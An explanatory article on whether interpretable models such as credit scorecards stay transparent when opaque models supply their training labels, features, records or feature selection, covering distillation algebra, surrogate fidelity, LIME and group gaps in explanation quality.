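# Does transparency survive when an opaque model shapes an interpretable model's training data?

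## What is transparent about an interpretable model, and how can an opaque model enter its training data?

An interpretable model, also called a transparent model, is a statistical model whose whole rule a person can read and apply, such as a short decision tree, a points score or a regression with only a few terms. An opaque model has a rule people cannot read, either because the model has too many parts to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. Lenders and hospitals use both kinds. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) describes a camp of researchers who would deploy only interpretable models. But an interpretable model learns its rule from data, and an opaque model may have produced some of those data.

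Training data are usually a table in which each row, or record, describes one case, such as a past loan applicant. Most columns hold features, which are facts about the applicant at the time of applying. One column holds the label, which the model has to predict. A label that records an observed event, such as whether the borrower repaid, is an outcome label. Fitting (or training) a model means choosing the numbers in its rule so that the rule's output matches the labels as closely as possible.

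The usual interpretable model in lending is the scorecard, or points score. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) defines scorecards as linear models that give each feature positive or negative points according to its weight in the final score. *An evolution in ML innovations that helps both lenders and consumers*, a 2018 white paper from FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, includes a sample scorecard in which an applicant with no serious missed payment gets 75 points and one who missed a payment in the last five months gets 10. A real FICO scorecard has between 12 and 20 such variables, but a hypothetical smaller lender might use a scorecard with four.

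| Question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Last serious missed payment | None on file | 40 |
| | Two years ago or more | 20 |
| | Less than two years ago | 0 |
| Share of credit limits in use | Under 30% | 30 |
| | 30% to 79% | 15 |
| | 80% or more | 0 |
| Length of credit history | Four years or more | 20 |
| | Under four years | 5 |
| Credit applications in the past six months | None or one | 10 |
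| | Two or more | 0 |

The lender approves anyone with 60 points or more. One applicant missed a payment three years ago, uses 45% of the available credit, has a six-year history and has applied nowhere else lately. A clerk adds 20, 15, 20 and 10, gets 65 and approves the loan. If the applicant had been using 85% of the credit, the total would have been 50, and the clerk could have named the line where the applicant lost the 15 points.

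### Three things a reader may want to see

People who ask this lender to be transparent may want different things. A refused applicant mostly wants the rule, which is the table itself. A statistician who has to rebuild the score next year needs to know how the lender fitted it, including why it assigned 40 points rather than 35 and whether a second attempt on the same data would give the same table. A regulator who suspects that loan officers used to turn away good customers needs the provenance of the data, the record of where the data came from and what people or programs did to them.

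The standard vocabulary for the first two comes from Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A model has simulatability if a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. It has decomposability if each input, number and calculation makes intuitive sense taken singly, and this requires inputs that people can interpret in the first place. Both concern the rule. Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, concerns the fitting: for a linear model one can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, and for a deep neural network one generally cannot. (The term has since drifted. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps all three of these names but uses "algorithmic transparency" for the openness of the path from input to output, which is the rule again.)

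Lipton also denies that any family of models is interpretable by nature. A deep enough tree or a long enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. FICO Score 9, for instance, has 13 scorecards for different groups of consumers, so the clerk would need some time to follow the whole model.

This scheme has no separate term for provenance, but one of Lipton's warnings is relevant to it: the weights of a linear model look intuitive but are fragile. For example, vaccination may show a positive or negative association with flu risk, depending on whether the analyst also included indicators of old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone reading the finished weights can see the sign of the association but not the features the analyst left out.

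The philosopher Kathleen Creel's scheme does include data. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes functional transparency (knowing which algorithm a program carries out), structural transparency (knowing how the code implements that algorithm) and run transparency (knowing the program as it ran on one occasion, with its actual hardware and input data). A machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, the learning algorithm and the one it produces. Functional transparency covers both, whereas Lipton's algorithmic transparency covers only the learning algorithm. Creel places decomposability under structural transparency, and argues that a system can have any of the three forms without the others.

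Risk scores for bail and sentencing often rely on the number of prior arrests. Where police arrest one racial group more readily for the same conduct, the score reflects that difference, and according to Creel nobody can find the problem by studying the algorithm or the code. One has to know how the data were collected, how they are distributed and how the software uses them. A learned model has two relevant runs, one that produces the rule and a later one that scores a given applicant. The origin of the training data is part of the first run, which the applicant never sees.

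For this purpose, developers have datasheets, which describe a dataset, and model cards, which describe a model. Datta and colleagues treat readable weights as a further layer of transparency beyond these documents, so the weights arguably cannot replace them.

### Four routes into the training data

**Labels.** Suppose the lender has a new type of loan on which hardly anyone has defaulted yet. Its analysts train a large opaque model on all the data they hold, use it to predict every past applicant's risk, and fit the points table to those predictions. Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation. The opaque model is the teacher, and its predictions are teacher labels.

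FICO did nearly this for a portfolio of home equity loans, as it describes in *Combining Machine Learning with Credit Risk Scorecards*. An analyst building a scorecard normally cuts each feature into bins and computes a "weight of evidence" for each bin, the logarithm of the ratio of the bin's share of all good loans to its share of all bad ones. Only 0.2% of the home equity loans had gone bad, too few to estimate these weights reliably. At that rate 10,000 loans contain 20 defaults, or an average of four in each of five bins. If one of those defaults falls in a neighbouring bin instead, so that the two bins hold five and three, their weights differ by about 0.5 when they would otherwise be equal. FICO therefore trained an ensemble of shallow trees, with up to thousands of trees and tens of thousands of parameters, and built a set of scorecards to match the ensemble's scores in each bin instead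 of the counts of good and bad loans. The company reports that the scorecards are almost as predictive as the ensemble.

An opaque model can supply **feature values**. Suppose the lender's application form asks what the loan is for, and a language model rates the realism of the repayment plan in each answer from one to five. The rating becomes a fifth question in the points table, where a four or five earns 10 points. The clerk can still add up the points. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) mentions a bolder use in lending research, in which ChatGPT extracted the "big five" personality traits from borrowers' descriptions of their loans. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) takes a language model's overall verdicts and its stated reasons, and derives scores on several named features that add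 up to each verdict. The demonstration used two sets of 100 school essays, but loan applications would also work.

Model outputs can also enter the training data less conspicuously. If an applicant leaves the income box blank and a model fills in a likely figure, the income column contains a model output alongside the reported incomes. An analyst also adds model outputs to the data by feeding a regression embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent texts or images.

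**Records.** The lender wants an outside contractor to build its score but is not allowed to share customer files. It trains a generative model on the files, uses it to produce 50,000 fictitious applicants with repayment histories, and sends those to the contractor. Such records, generated by a model rather than observed, are called synthetic data. The contractor fits the points table without seeing a real customer's file.

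In **selection**, the opaque model decides which values and labels are used, though all of them may be genuine. It might discard rows that look like fraud, pick the lender's four questions out of 300 candidates, or set the cutoff at 80% of credit limits. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) trained an opaque ensemble on data from the loan platform Lending Club and ranked its features with SHAP, a method that splits each prediction into a contribution from every feature. They kept the top ten features, a reduction of 88.5%, and the interpretable models they trained on those ten predicted about as well as the ensemble.

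A language model can also do the selecting. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) proposes a method in which a language model suggests rules for a medical checklist, and a fixed program tests each rule against patient data and accepts or rejects it. One resulting checklist, for the risk of death in cystic fibrosis, has four rules worth one point each and puts anyone with two points in the high-risk group. One of the rules is a fall of at least 15% in a measure of lung function from the patient's five-year best. The program uses recorded outcomes to choose the rules, but it can choose only from those the language model suggested.

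The routes can run together. Meirman, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *SHAPoint*, train an opaque ensemble on outcome labels and compute its SHAP contributions, which for an applicant or patient x satisfy f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁(x) + … + φₚ(x), where f(x) is the ensemble's prediction and φⱼ(x) the part due to feature j. They keep the features with the largest average contributions. For each one they grow a small tree that predicts φⱼ from that feature alone. The tree's branches become the bins, and each bin's average contribution, measured from the lowest bin and scaled to a whole number, becomes its points. The outcome itself plays no direct part after the first step, so the ensemble has selected the variables and the cut-points and has also supplied the targets for the points. On 70,000 records of cardiovascular disease, a score with three features and at most four bins each reached an AUC of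 0.784, against 0.799 for the ensemble. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than one without it; 0.5 is guessing.)

### Why a developer would do this

Scarce labels are probably the most defensible reason to use a model to produce training data. FICO had too few defaults, and every lender knows the outcome only for applicants it accepted. Guessing what the rejected applicants would have done is called reject inference. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) filters the rejected applicants first, then has a model label those it is most confident about. That model is a penalised logistic regression, chosen partly because its probabilities are better calibrated than those of a boosted ensemble, so labels that come from a model need not come from an opaque one. Where a lender has no usable outcomes, a language model can now offer a weak substitute. *JevRisk*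 (2026) ranks loan applicants without task-specific training and reaches an AUC of 0.628 on one set of real applicants, compared with 0.587 for a plain count of warning signs.

Accuracy is a less consistent reason to use an opaque model. When FICO trained opaque models on the same millions of credit files as its Score 9, the best of them improved the separation of defaulters from other borrowers by less than 2%. But the opaque model took only about 40 hours to build, compared with about 800 for the scorecards. The FICO white paper therefore recommends building the opaque model first and then approximating it closely with scorecards, through a largely automated process in which experts can impose constraints. FICO has put into use a British customer score built this way.

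American law requires lenders to give reasons when they turn someone down, and FICO cites this duty as a particular difficulty for opaque models. Schwartz and colleagues address the models banks use to calculate their own regulatory capital. Opaque models can also cause commercial problems. In the white paper's simulation, paying down card debt lowered the opaque model's score for 9.2% of consumers, a result lenders would not want to explain, and lowered the FICO score for none. A rule that requires only the final model to be readable leaves a developer free to use an unreadable one beforehand. FICO says the second step will "transmute" the algorithmic model into a scorecard that respects legal and operational limits.

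### Students and surrogates

If the lender has distilled its opaque model into the points table, the same table could serve as a student or a surrogate. A student is an interpretable model that learned from a teacher's outputs and then works on its own. The table is a student if the lender retires the opaque model and lets the clerk decide from the table. It is a surrogate if the lender keeps the opaque model for its decisions and gives the table to anyone who asks how they are made.

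The literature does not use separate names for a surrogate, which explains an opaque model, and a student, which replaces it. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) uses "model distillation" for building a readable model that mimics a neural network in order to explain it, while FICO's "Student" replaces its teacher in use. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) instead distinguishes transparent models from explanations produced after the fact, which can mislead. It counts scorecards as transparent because people can inspect and audit them without complex auxiliary tools, and it lists surrogates among the after-the-fact explanations.

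Surrogates and students need different tests. A surrogate needs fidelity, meaning agreement with its teacher on a stated set of inputs, because wherever the two disagree, the surrogate misdescribes the decision somebody received. A student makes the decisions itself, so it cannot misdescribe them. It needs accuracy, meaning agreement with what happened in the world, and fidelity to the teacher matters only as a means to that.

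A recent method falls between the two. Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, fit a new linear model for every new case. The teacher's predictions determine which past records weigh most in the fit, and its prediction for the new case is added as one artificial observation. The linear model alone gives the answer, so Craig and colleagues can fairly call it a predictor rather than an after-the-fact explanation. In a test on the fuel economy of cars, its squared error was 5.59, close to the teacher's 5.25 and about half the 10.81 of a single linear model for all cars. But the teacher is still needed after training, because it has to run again for each new car, and it may use features that the linear model does not contain.

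A lender that uses a student model can show an applicant the exact rule that decided the case. The student may still launder the teacher's assumptions by letting readers attribute them to recorded outcomes or to accountable human judgement. Whether it does depends on what else those readers can see. An opaque model can enter the training data through labels, feature values, records or selection, so the question for each route is which of three kinds of transparency it damages: that of the rule, the fitting or the data's provenance.

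## What does a student inherit from its teacher?

When an opaque model supplies the labels, it influences the numbers in the student's rule. For a regression fitted by squared loss (the average squared gap between prediction and label), one can show algebraically that the student inherits exactly the part of the teacher's error that the student's features can express.

### The algebra of copying

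The outcome Y is 1 if a borrower defaults and 0 otherwise, and m is the true default rate among applicants with the same features. The teacher predicts f = m + b, where b is its error and may differ between applicants. The student must come from a class G of simple rules, for example all weighted sums of four chosen features plus a constant. G is linear, meaning that the sum of any two rules in G, or any multiple of one, is also in G. Points tables with fixed bins form such a class if we ignore rounding to whole points, because each bin is equivalent to a yes-or-no feature with a weight.

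If the lender trains a rule g on outcome labels, its average squared error splits in two (E stands for the average over all applicants):

E[(Y − g)²] = E[(Y − m)²] + E[(m − g)²]

The cross term vanishes because Y equals m on average among applicants with the same features. No rule can reduce the first term, which is the luck in individual outcomes. So the best g is the member of G closest to m, called the projection of m onto G and written Pm. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) gives the same result for ordinary linear regression. The best linear fit to the outcomes has the same coefficients as the best linear fit to their true average, even if the true average is not linear.

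If the lender trains on teacher labels instead, the best student is Pf. What a projection leaves out has an average product of zero with every rule in G, and this property identifies the projection. It holds for m − Pm and for b − Pb, so it holds for their sum, and therefore

Pf = Pm + Pb

Pm is the student that unlimited outcome labels would have produced. Pb is the inherited assumption, all of it. The student's error on real outcomes is then

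E[(Y − Pf)²] = E[(Y − m)²] + E[(m − Pm)²] + E[(Pb)²]

which is luck, plus the cost of using a simple rule, plus the cost of the inheritance.

More teacher labels bring the fitted student closer to Pf, not to Pm, so they do not change the last term. In *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) prove a looser result that covers many other kinds of model. They bound the gap between a model's measured error on N teacher labels and its true error. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The other part depends on how far the teacher's probabilities are from the true ones, and it dominates once N is large.

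The algebra applies to a decision tree only once its splits are fixed. Each leaf then holds the average of m plus the average of b over the applicants who land there. If the teacher's labels also determine the splits, b can change the shape of the tree, and the contributions of m and b are no longer simply additive.

### Three errors and their copies

Suppose half of a lender's applicants have been in their job for less than two years (x = 1) and half for longer (x = 0). Half of each group lives in the northern district (z = 1). True default risk is 0.10 + 0.20x, so the district has no effect on it.

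If the teacher wrongly adds 0.10 for the northern district, a student with both features copies the teacher perfectly, as 0.10 + 0.20x + 0.10z. Anyone can read the inherited assumption as a line in the table and dispute it. The assumption raises the student's squared error by 0.005, since half the applicants get a prediction that is off by 0.10. That increase would be easy to overlook, because luck alone contributes 0.15.

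A reader cannot tell from this table that the 0.10 is wrong, because a teacher that had correctly learned of a real difference between the districts would have produced the same student. Disclosing how the student was fitted does not help, since anyone who repeats the regression on the same teacher labels will get the same 0.10. Outcomes would settle the matter, since with 1,000 of them the lender could measure the district's effect to within about 0.05 either way.

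Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, prove a related limit for linear students that learn only from a teacher's predictions on new, unlabelled records. Such a student may do better or worse than its teacher. With the right weight, which can be negative, a weighted combination of student and teacher does better than the teacher alone for almost any settings of the two regressions. Nobody can work out that weight from unlabelled records and the teacher's outputs, however many there are, but a small separate sample with outcome labels is enough.

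The case is more awkward if the lender leaves the district out of the student's inputs. Suppose the table instead records whether the applicant has a prepaid phone (w = 1), and w matches z for 80% of people in either district. A student trained on outcomes would give w no weight, because phone type is unrelated to default here. But the teacher's labels are higher in the north, where 80% of prepaid customers live, compared with 20% of the others. The average teacher error is therefore 0.08 for prepaid customers and 0.02 for the others, and the student becomes 0.12 + 0.20x + 0.06w.

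The student's fidelity, measured by R² (the share of the variation in the teacher's predictions that the student reproduces), is 0.87. Its table now contains the district assumption as a modest increase in risk for prepaid phones. A reader might find that increase plausible, and the word "district" appears nowhere in the table. The student also overestimates risk by 0.08 for applicants who have a prepaid phone and live outside the north. They make up one applicant in ten, and the teacher scored all of them correctly.

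If the lender also removes the phone question, the student becomes 0.15 + 0.20x. The constant now includes the teacher's error, which raises everyone's predicted risk by 0.05. This does no harm if the lender only ranks applicants, but it does if the lender uses the predicted risk to set interest rates or compares it with a fixed cutoff.

In the third case the student has both x and z again, but the teacher's error is narrower. It adds 0.10 only for northern applicants with short tenure and scores everyone else correctly. An additive student cannot reproduce this, because it gives each feature a single weight regardless of the others. Its closest fit is 0.075 + 0.25x + 0.05z.

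| Applicant | True risk | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tenure, elsewhere | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| Long tenure, north | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| Short tenure, elsewhere | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.325 |
| Short tenure, north | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.375 |

The student overestimates the risk of two groups that the teacher scored correctly and underestimates the risk of a third, despite a fidelity of 0.96 that would please most developers. Only the group that the teacher scored unfairly gets a fairer score from the student. The same table would also mislead as a surrogate for the teacher, because it shows a penalty for all northerners that the teacher does not apply.

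These weights also depend on which applicants the lender asks the teacher to score. If 90% of them had short tenure instead of half, the same teacher would produce the student 0.055 + 0.25x + 0.09z, in which the district counts for nearly twice as much. Buja and colleagues treat this as a general feature of fitting a linear model to anything nonlinear. Ding (2024) illustrates it in *Linear Model and Extensions* with a curve equal to the square of its input. The best straight line through the curve is flat if the inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, has a slope of 1 if they run from 0 to 1, and has a slope of −1 if they run from −1 to 0. A teacher with an error of that shape could pass on a penalty, a bonus or neither, depending on the sample. Explaining a student's weight therefore requires knowing where the unlabelled records came from as well as knowing the teacher.

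### Why a lender might accept the inheritance

So far the comparison has been with a student trained on unlimited outcomes, which no lender has. A single outcome is a crude measure of an applicant's risk. Among 100 applicants whose true risk is 0.10, the observed default rate has a standard error of 0.03, so it could easily be 5% or 15%. A perfect teacher would label each applicant 0.10. A label that gives a probability instead of a yes or no is called a soft label.

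Menon and colleagues prove that training on the true probabilities instead of outcomes never makes the measured error of a given model more variable, and usually makes it less variable. They then trained linear students on artificial data with ten features and known true probabilities, using between 5 and 500 cases and repeating each test 100 times. With few cases, students trained on the true probabilities were noticeably more accurate than those trained on outcomes, and the advantage narrowed as the number of cases increased.

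In the lender's example, we can estimate how many recorded outcomes a student needs before it does better without a flawed teacher. A student that estimates three numbers (a constant and two weights) from n outcomes has an expected excess error of about 3 × 0.15 / n, where 0.15 is the squared error due to luck. The teacher that adds 0.10 for the whole northern district adds 0.005 to its student's error, which equals the error from using outcomes at n = 90. With fewer outcomes than that, the lender gets more accurate predictions on average from the biased teacher. The narrower error in the third case adds only about 0.0019, so the break-even point rises to about 240 outcomes. A lender with thousands of usable outcomes and a three-line table has little to gain from any teacher with errors of this size.

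This calculation assumes that the teacher's error does not depend on the lender's own data. If the teacher learned from the same 90 outcomes, however, it can only pool the evidence they contain, and it may also memorise them. Dao, Kamath and colleagues (2021) show in *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* that a teacher that predicts new cases well can still make its student worse if it labels the records it was trained on and the labels reflect chance features of those records. They recommend cross-fitting, in which the developer trains the teacher on one part of the data and has it label another.

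A good teacher in this sense estimates probabilities accurately, which a teacher can fail to do even if it makes few mistakes. Menon and colleagues distorted the true probabilities while keeping every case on the same side of 50%. The resulting teachers were equally accurate at picking the likelier class, but their linear students differed in accuracy, and the undistorted teacher had the best student. In another test, they distilled decision trees into a student tree four levels deep. The best student came from a teacher with six levels, whose probabilities were also the closest to the truth, while deeper teachers did worse. A lender that chooses a teacher by how many defaulters it catches could easily pick one that produces a worse student.

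Outcomes can also correct a teacher. The average of Y − f in each part of the table estimates the inherited error with its sign reversed, so the lender could in principle remove the error. Under squared loss, however, the full correction cancels the teacher's labels and leaves an ordinary regression on the noisy outcomes. Dao and colleagues found the same tradeoff between bias and noise with other loss functions, and proposed a partial correction that keeps some of the teacher's bias to reduce the noise. Together with cross-fitting, it improved students' AUC by up to 4% on five tabular datasets.

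They also construct a case that shows the effect of the correction alone. The teacher predicts one number for everybody, the average outcome shrunk slightly towards zero, and the student copies it. As the number of cases n grows, the teacher shrinks less, but the student's squared error still falls only in proportion to 1/√n. With the correction, it falls in proportion to 1/n. For 10,000 cases, ignoring constants, the squared error is 0.01 without the correction and 0.0001 with it. Both students consist of a single number, so readability doesn't explain the difference.

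### Errors too complicated to copy

A simple student can also fail to inherit its teacher's error. Suppose the teacher adds 0.05 to the risk of northern applicants with short tenure and non-northern applicants with long tenure, and subtracts 0.05 from everyone else's. The errors cancel for each value of x and each value of z, so Pb is zero. The additive student is then 0.10 + 0.20x, which is exactly right. Its fidelity is only 0.80, while the student in the third case inherited an error and had a fidelity of 0.96.

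*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar et al., 2024) proves a general form of this for squared loss. It studies a strong model that learns from a weaker one, but the same geometry applies here. If the student's class contains the truth and every blend of any two of its members, the student's squared error is lower than the teacher's by at least the squared disagreement between them. This is Pythagoras's theorem, with the teacher's error as the hypotenuse. In the third case, the teacher's squared error is 0.0025 and the student's is 0.001875, and the difference of 0.000625 equals their squared disagreement. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy, the loss used in logistic regression, which is closer to what lenders use.

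The condition that the class contains the truth matters a good deal, because a points table with four questions rarely captures all of m, and whatever it misses adds to the student's error. The student is more accurate than its teacher only if the part of the teacher's error it leaves out, E[(b − Pb)²], is larger than the part of the truth it leaves out, E[(m − Pm)²]. The second quantity is probably small on FICO's credit files, where opaque models barely improved on the scorecards, but it would be very large on medical images.

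A student inherits the teacher's errors that do not average out within a bin or a leaf. If a large ensemble scores one applicant too high and the next too low, a five-bin feature will average out most of the error. If the ensemble scores a whole district too high, or everyone with a short credit history, the student will learn that error wherever it has a feature that correlates with the group. Simplicity therefore removes individual errors but keeps group-wide biases, which is roughly the opposite of what a regulator would want.

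### Insurance costs and house prices

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) compared three models on a public dataset of medical insurance costs: a linear regression trained on the costs, a small neural network, and a linear surrogate trained on the network's predictions. The surrogate reproduced the network with a fidelity of 0.92. Against the actual costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, the regression 0.78, and the surrogate only 0.67. A developer who used the surrogate as a student would have predicted costs less accurately than one who trained a linear regression on the costs themselves, without a teacher.

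Eshbaugh argues that the network's advantage lies in parts of its function that a linear model cannot capture. This explains why a surrogate fails to rise above 0.78, since no linear model could, but not why one falls below it. For a surrogate to fall below 0.78, the network must have made an error that a linear model can copy.

The projection formula limits how low the surrogate's R² can fall. With the variance of the costs set to 1, the ordinary regression leaves a squared error of 0.22 and the network leaves 0.13. The surrogate's error is the regression's 0.22 plus the inherited part of the network's error, which is at most 0.13, so its R² is at least 1 − 0.35, or 0.65. The reported 0.67 is above this minimum, but it requires 0.11 of the network's 0.13 to be linear. A linear correction would then have raised the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98, and it is hard to believe that training left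 so much error that was so easy to remove.

The more likely explanation is that the formula describes exact fits to a whole population, while these models were fitted to a modest sample. Eshbaugh also gives only one score per model, with no measure of how much it would vary. The result illustrates that high fidelity and poor accuracy can occur together, but it is weak evidence of how often they do or how large the gap between them is.

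In a second experiment, on California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of the income range and tested them there and at both ends. Eshbaugh's 2026 poster on the same work gives the full figures, with errors as root mean squares.

| Income band | Fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | 0.651 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
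| Highest 10% | 0.675 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate matches the network about equally well in the middle of the range and at the top, but it predicts much worse than the network in the middle and better at the top. The parts of the network's function that a linear model could not copy apparently improved predictions in the middle, where the network had been trained, and worsened them among the richest households. They still helped at the bottom, although the surrogate no longer resembled the network much there. The algebra of copying guarantees nothing at either end, because the projection was onto the middle of the range. The comparison also lacks a linear model trained on the prices themselves, so it cannot distinguish what the surrogate inherited from the errors any linear model would have made.

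## What does a high fidelity score leave out?

When a lender keeps using an opaque model and publishes a surrogate to explain it, readers learn about the opaque model's rule only through the surrogate. The usual evidence that the surrogate is good is a fidelity score, which is an average over some set of inputs. The choice of inputs can affect the score as much as either model does. Eshbaugh's surrogate for house prices matched the network it was explaining far better in the middle of the income range than at the bottom.

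Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, makes the inputs part of the definition. Let f(x) be the teacher's predicted probability for an input x, g(x) the surrogate's, and μ the distribution that supplies the test inputs. The disagreement between the two models is

D(g, f) = E[(g(X) − f(X))²], with X drawn from μ

and lower disagreement means higher fidelity. The outcome Y does not appear in the formula, so D does not measure accuracy.

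If we divide the inputs into regions A₁ to A_K, the total is a weighted average:

D = μ(A₁)D₁ + … + μ(A_K)D_K

Here μ(A₁) is the share of inputs that fall in the first region and D₁ is the disagreement there. Suppose a surrogate is off by 0.02 for 95% of applicants and by 0.30 for the other 5%. Its total disagreement is 0.0049, the same as if it were off by 0.07 for everybody. No applicant has an error of 0.07, and someone who sees only the total cannot know that one in 20 has an error of 0.30, about four times as large.

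### Global and local surrogates

A global surrogate approximates the teacher across the whole range of inputs, as Eshbaugh's linear models did. A local surrogate approximates it only around one case, on the theory that even a very curved function is nearly straight over a small enough range. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is the best-known method for building local surrogates.

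*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) describes how LIME explains one applicant's score. LIME generates altered copies of the applicant's record (1,000 in the paper's tests), has the teacher score each copy, and fits a linear model to those scores, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's weights are the explanation. LIME chooses the rule g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how much g disagrees with the teacher f, π sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance, and Ω penalises complicated rules.

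The opaque model supplies the labels here too, but LIME generates the records it labels. This leaves open whether the linear model is accurate at the point it is supposed to explain, and whether the generated records resemble real people.

### A good average with a bad centre

Burger tested the first of these on an artificial problem with two input features, where a small neural network had to separate two interlocking half-moons of points. Burger picked 50 places where the network was undecided, with a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. Around each, Burger scattered 3,000 random points, fitted a logistic regression to the network's outputs there, and measured the disagreement between the two models on 4,500 new points from the same distribution.

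| Distance from the explained point | Share of test points | Squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| All | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The surrogates were worst near the points they were meant to explain. At those exact points, their probabilities differed from the network's by 0.19 on average. The total disagreement hardly reflects this because few test points fall nearby. Doubling the disagreement in the inner region would have raised the total only from 0.054 to 0.058.

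The last column is Burger's skill score, which compares the surrogate with a simpler predictor r:

skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

A skill of 1 means exact agreement with the teacher, 0 means that the surrogate does no better than r, and a negative value means that it does worse. In this test r was a constant, the network's average probability over the points used for fitting. Without such a comparison, a disagreement of 0.05 or 0.0005 is hard to judge. If a lender's teacher predicts a risk between 0.01 and 0.05 for every applicant, a "surrogate" that always answers 0.03 has a disagreement of at most 0.0004 and explains nothing. The same goes for simple agreement on decisions, since a rule that approves everyone agrees 95% of the time with a teacher that approves 95% of applicants. (R², the measure of fidelity in the previous section, avoids this problem. It is the skill score with the teacher's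 average on the test inputs as the reference.)

The skill score shows that the surrogates' advantage over the constant is much smaller near the explained points than elsewhere. The larger disagreement in the table near those points therefore can't be due only to the network's output changing more there, since that would make any predictor less accurate, including the constant.

Burger's design makes the contrast large. All 50 points lie on the boundary between the two classes, and the random scatter has a standard deviation of 1, while each half-moon is only about two units wide. The "local" surrogates so had to fit most of the dataset, and a tighter scatter would probably have helped. Still, LIME's users also have to choose a width, and applicants close to the cutoff are probably the most likely to ask for an explanation.

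### Records of people who could not exist

Burger's second experiment used American census records with five numerical features: age, years of education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. For each of 250 people, Burger generated 5,000 altered records by adding Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every feature. About 73% of the altered records were impossible, mostly because they had a negative capital gain or loss. Most people have zero for both, so noise pushes each below zero half the time, and at least one is negative in three records out of four. The rate was still 73% when Burger gave the noise the same correlations as the real data. When Burger instead drew from the 150 most similar real records, the rate fell to zero.

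This result covers only two ways of adding noise, not LIME in general. On a different set of six features without the capital columns, only 0.2% of the records from LIME's own sampler broke a physical limit. But a detector for unusual combinations of features flagged 36% of the sampler's records, compared with 10% of real records the detector had not seen.

A teacher's training does not determine how it scores a person with a negative capital loss. A surrogate that fits such records well has learned something true about the teacher, but not how it treats real applicants. As the previous section showed, the weights of a linear copy depend on which inputs the teacher scores, so records of impossible people can change the explanation a real person receives. Burger adds that impossible inputs do not by themselves make a surrogate inaccurate, and that someone testing a model's robustness may want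 them.

### Some groups get worse explanations

The regions in the weighted average can also be groups of people. If a surrogate agrees with its teacher on only 70% of decisions for a group that makes up 5% of applicants, and on 95% of decisions for everyone else, its overall agreement is still almost 94%.

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for such gaps in four datasets on income, passing the bar exam, death in intensive care and reoffending. On each, they trained a neural network and a logistic regression as teachers, then explained both with LIME, SHAP, an additive model (which sums a separate curve for each feature) and a small decision tree.

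The largest gap was in the bar exam data, which covers five racial groups. LIME's agreement with the neural network was 21.4 percentage points lower for the worst-served group than on average. The gaps were smaller for the global surrogates, at 13.5 points for the additive model and 11.5 for the tree. In the reoffending data, no group was more than a point below average. The gaps were also small, at most 3.7 points, whenever the teacher was a logistic regression, presumably because a simple surrogate can easily copy a simple teacher.

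The group with the lowest fidelity can be the majority. For the network that predicted income, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women, and the lower score was 6.9 points below the average. With only two groups, those figures imply that the group with lower fidelity made up about two-thirds of the records, which in this dataset means men.

SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, because its contributions are defined to add up to the teacher's prediction. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues restricted it to fewer features, as developers often do to keep an explanation short. A surrogate can also look fairer than the model it explains.

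In an independent study, *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) also found group differences, using six explanation methods on three datasets. The differences were again more common for complex teachers. Some of their tests come closer to measuring the teacher's reasons than agreement on predictions does. These tests add a little noise to every feature except those the explanation ranks highest, then record how far the teacher's prediction moves. If it moves a lot, the explanation has left out something important.

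Mhasawade and colleagues used simulations to find what caused the gaps. Having few records from one group made little difference, at most 1.6 points. The largest gaps appeared when a feature had a different relationship to the outcome in each group, as when longer working hours raise income more for one sex than for the other. In the most extreme version, LIME's fidelity to a neural network differed by 27.6 points between the groups. The gap was generally smaller if the network had group membership as an input, provided membership affected the outcome. On the census data, where they detected a difference of this kind between men and women, the gaps were 4.6 to 7.8 points.

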